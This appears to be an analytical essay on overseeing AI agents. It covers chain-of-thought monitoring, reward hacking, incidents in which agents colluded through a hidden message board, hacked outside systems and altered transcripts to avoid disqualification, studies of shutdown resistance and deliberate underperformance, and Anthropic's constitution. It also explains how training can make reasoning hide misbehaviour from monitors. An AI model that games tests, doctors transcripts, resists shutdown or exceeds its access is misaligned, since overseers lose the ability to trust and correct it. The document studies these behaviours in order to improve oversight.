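The drawback of not penalising the reasoning is that cheating reaches 84% of attempts in the same columns. The developer can see most of the cheating but has given up the most direct way to correct it. OpenAI acknowledges that penalising the reasoning may improve performance in the short run, which makes it harder for a company racing its competitors to keep holding back. Unrestricted reasoning may also be unfit to show to customers, so OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise it for them.

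Developers can still act on what a monitor finds. They can fix the flawed test so that cheating no longer earns a reward, which works equally well whether the model cheats openly or silently. Anthropic says it is fixing or removing training tasks that encourage misbehaviour. A developer can also block a harmful action during use without feeding the incident back into training. But a developer that keeps adjusting training until the monitor stops flagging problems also selects for hidden misbehaviour, though more weakly, because it will stop adjusting even if the model has only become harder to read.

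*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, found that penalizing only a model's outputs during training can still make its reasoning look safer than it is. A model that learns to produce innocent-looking answers may also learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning. Such reasoning may also make an innocent-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper introduces partial remedies for both effects.

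In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models learned to cheat while their reasoning described honest work, even though misbehaviour was not penalised. The researchers did add a routine penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. Honest-sounding reasoning was presumably closer to how the models had written before, so this penalty favoured it.

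Anthropic has also accidentally trained on its models' reasoning more than once. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research warns that later models could inherit the distorted reasoning if Anthropic uses the affected models to help train them. Redwood adds that not much of Anthropic's safety case currently depends on reading the reasoning.

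Models also need to write less down than they used to. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tested leading models for AISI and found that many of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can do more without writing has more ways to misbehave silently, and a careless penalty could select for any of them.

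### Do models hide because they expect a check?

The best evidence against strategic hiding comes from companies testing their own models. Google built tests to tempt Gemini 4 Argon into sabotaging the systems that monitor it. The model didn't, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up gave the models access. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. It then had software scan about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. It found no other case as severe.

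Anthropic did find recklessness and *biased reasoning*, a tendency to read evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept asserting that its surroundings were simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. Anthropic's new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but another of its newer monitors, which reads reasoning after the fact, would have missed that incident because the model's account misled it. A developer can therefore fail to notice misbehaviour even when the model isn't trying to hide it.

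When asked follow-up questions, Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit that it might have done harm if Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. This is weak evidence that it answered strategically, though its answers were inconsistent in other ways too.

The finding of no concealment depends partly on the models' reasoning, which Redwood Research gives some grounds to distrust. But Anthropic also reran the incidents from various points with altered evidence and looked at the models' internal activity. It withdrew its first account, which had taken the models' statements about the simulation at face value.

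Other tests did find strategic behaviour. According to Ifeng, AISI reports that models sometimes perform differently depending on whether they are being monitored. In a separate study, Anthropic found transcripts in which models, including an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, secretly sabotaged AI research that they objected to. The study leads with the clearest examples of each behaviour, so they show that models can do this but not how often they would in ordinary work.

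The largest case comes from a hacking test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with tens of thousands of agents it meant to keep apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

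Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They found illegitimate answers that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so some tried to alter the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found alterations, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

Expecting a check was enough to keep the agents from simple cheating, but it also led them to hide what they were doing. Danish taxpayers who expected an audit declared more income, but they could obey the law and still keep most of their money, whereas an agent with an impossible task had no honest way to pass. If OpenAI had let agents report a broken task without penalty, the agents would have had less reason to tamper with anything, although some might have done so anyway.

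The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives a reason not to generalise too far from the 1,200 agents. They probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they aren't typical of the rest. They were trying to deceive a scorer, and nothing suggests that they wanted to escape human control as such. This difference in motive matters less to someone investigating afterwards, who has to rely on the same transcripts either way.

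### Cheating that spread after rejection

Catching one agent cheating might at least discourage others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code couldn't pass. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

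Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone. That rose to 94% when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result. When they could see only honest work, 4% cheated.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw those cheats, 59 went on to cheat, although nearly all the examples were labeled "rejected".

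Rejection did not provoke cheating. In another of the experiments, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the agents read that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Disapproval therefore had some effect, but a weak one, probably because a rejected cheat still showed the agents code that passed a test no honest solution could pass. In the decision rule's terms, the label gave the agents a reason to expect a penalty (s), but the example made cheating easier. An overseer could avoid making cheating easier by keeping rejected cheats out of the record that other agents read.

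Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite being warned.

The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

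### The power to stop

A developer that can stop an agent at any moment depends less on judging it correctly beforehand. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published that November, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

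That would have been fast enough for the July incident. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, or roughly ten a minute, so they would have sent about six more before the halt took effect. Noticing the activity days earlier would have helped OpenAI far more than a faster halt.

A model working towards a goal can have a reason to resist being stopped, even without a fear of death. Being stopped would leave the goal unmet, a loss (L) the model can avoid by interfering. In 2025 Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests dangerous AI behaviour, published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*. They gave models simple problems and announced a shutdown before the work was complete. Several leading models of the time sometimes interfered with the shutdown, even when explicitly told not to. In some set-ups, a model did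 so in up to 97% of runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of these tests in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They found that the resistance disappeared in the models they tried once they clearly instructed the models to put allowing the shutdown ahead of finishing the task. This suggests that the resistance came more from confusion about conflicting instructions than from a wish to survive. Palisade's researchers agreed that wording made a large difference but still found some resistance when the instructions were clear. These models are now several generations old.

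Besides being stopped, a model might try to avoid losing an ability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an earlier test in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. In that test, several models did badly on purpose to avoid *unlearning*, which is training that removes an ability, although the testers had given them no goal to protect. This behaviour was plainly strategic, but the setting was artificial.

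The security incidents at Anthropic give mixed evidence. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that its surroundings were real became unambiguous. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, though it carried on in most reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 needed a way to stop itself, as it broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

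### Explaining oversight to the model

Anthropic has also tried to change its models' values. In January 2026 it published *Claude's new constitution*, a document it uses to train its general-access models. The new version explains the reasons behind its principles, which the earlier version only listed, and keeps firm rules for some especially dangerous cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, meaning it should not undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Anthropic's stated reason is that a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it.

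Under the constitution, Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it may not resist oversight through lies or sabotage. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of the models it releases, and says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. Those promises reduce what a model stands to lose from a shutdown, but they don't give a model that just wants to finish its task any less reason to avoid one.

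Explaining the reasons for a rule might lead a model to follow it even when nobody can enforce it. A model that has learned only to avoid penalties has no reason to comply when it detects no monitoring, but one that accepts the purpose of oversight would still comply. The two are hard to tell apart, because a model could learn to recite the reasons without acting on them.

Some of Anthropic's results suggest that training of this general kind can change behaviour. When the company added more alignment exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning became less common on a test the exercises hadn't covered. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 4.7 also became much less likely to go through with its attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. None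 of these results isolates the effect of giving reasons. A direct test would train one copy of a model on bare rules and another on the same rules with explanations, then compare them in situations where neither expects to be checked.

### Agents compared with firms and states

The comparison is strongest where the overseen party acts on what it expects the overseer to do. OpenAI's agents tampered with transcripts because they expected a check that didn't exist, much as the International Criminal Court replaced its software ahead of a cut-off that may never apply to software. Overseers have to consider the powers the other side believes they have as well as the powers they actually have.

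The tax comparison also holds, up to a point, for reporting. A model's reasoning is like income that only the earner reports, while a log kept by an outside system is like a bank's report to the tax office. The comparison fails when a developer penalises cheating only if the model's reasoning mentions it. The Danish authority fined people for failing to declare income, but this penalty in effect punishes disclosure, so models can be expected to disclose cheating less often.

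A weaker form of selection also happens among firms. If inspectors shut down only the smugglers they can find, the ones still in business will be those who hide well. But that takes years, and the survivors usually know they are hiding. Training can, in one run, produce a model that hides well without the model having decided to.

A model also can't enforce a promise made to it. A customer can sue a supplier over a broken contract, and a state can retaliate, but a model can judge a promise to preserve its weights only by the developer's record. If that record matters to models at all, developers who deceive them in tests may later lose their trust.

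Unlike any other overseer, the developer can put the same model back into the same situation hundreds of times, change one fact and see whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic did with its incidents. Nobody can test, for example, whether India would have built its own reactors if Canada had continued nuclear cooperation after 1974.
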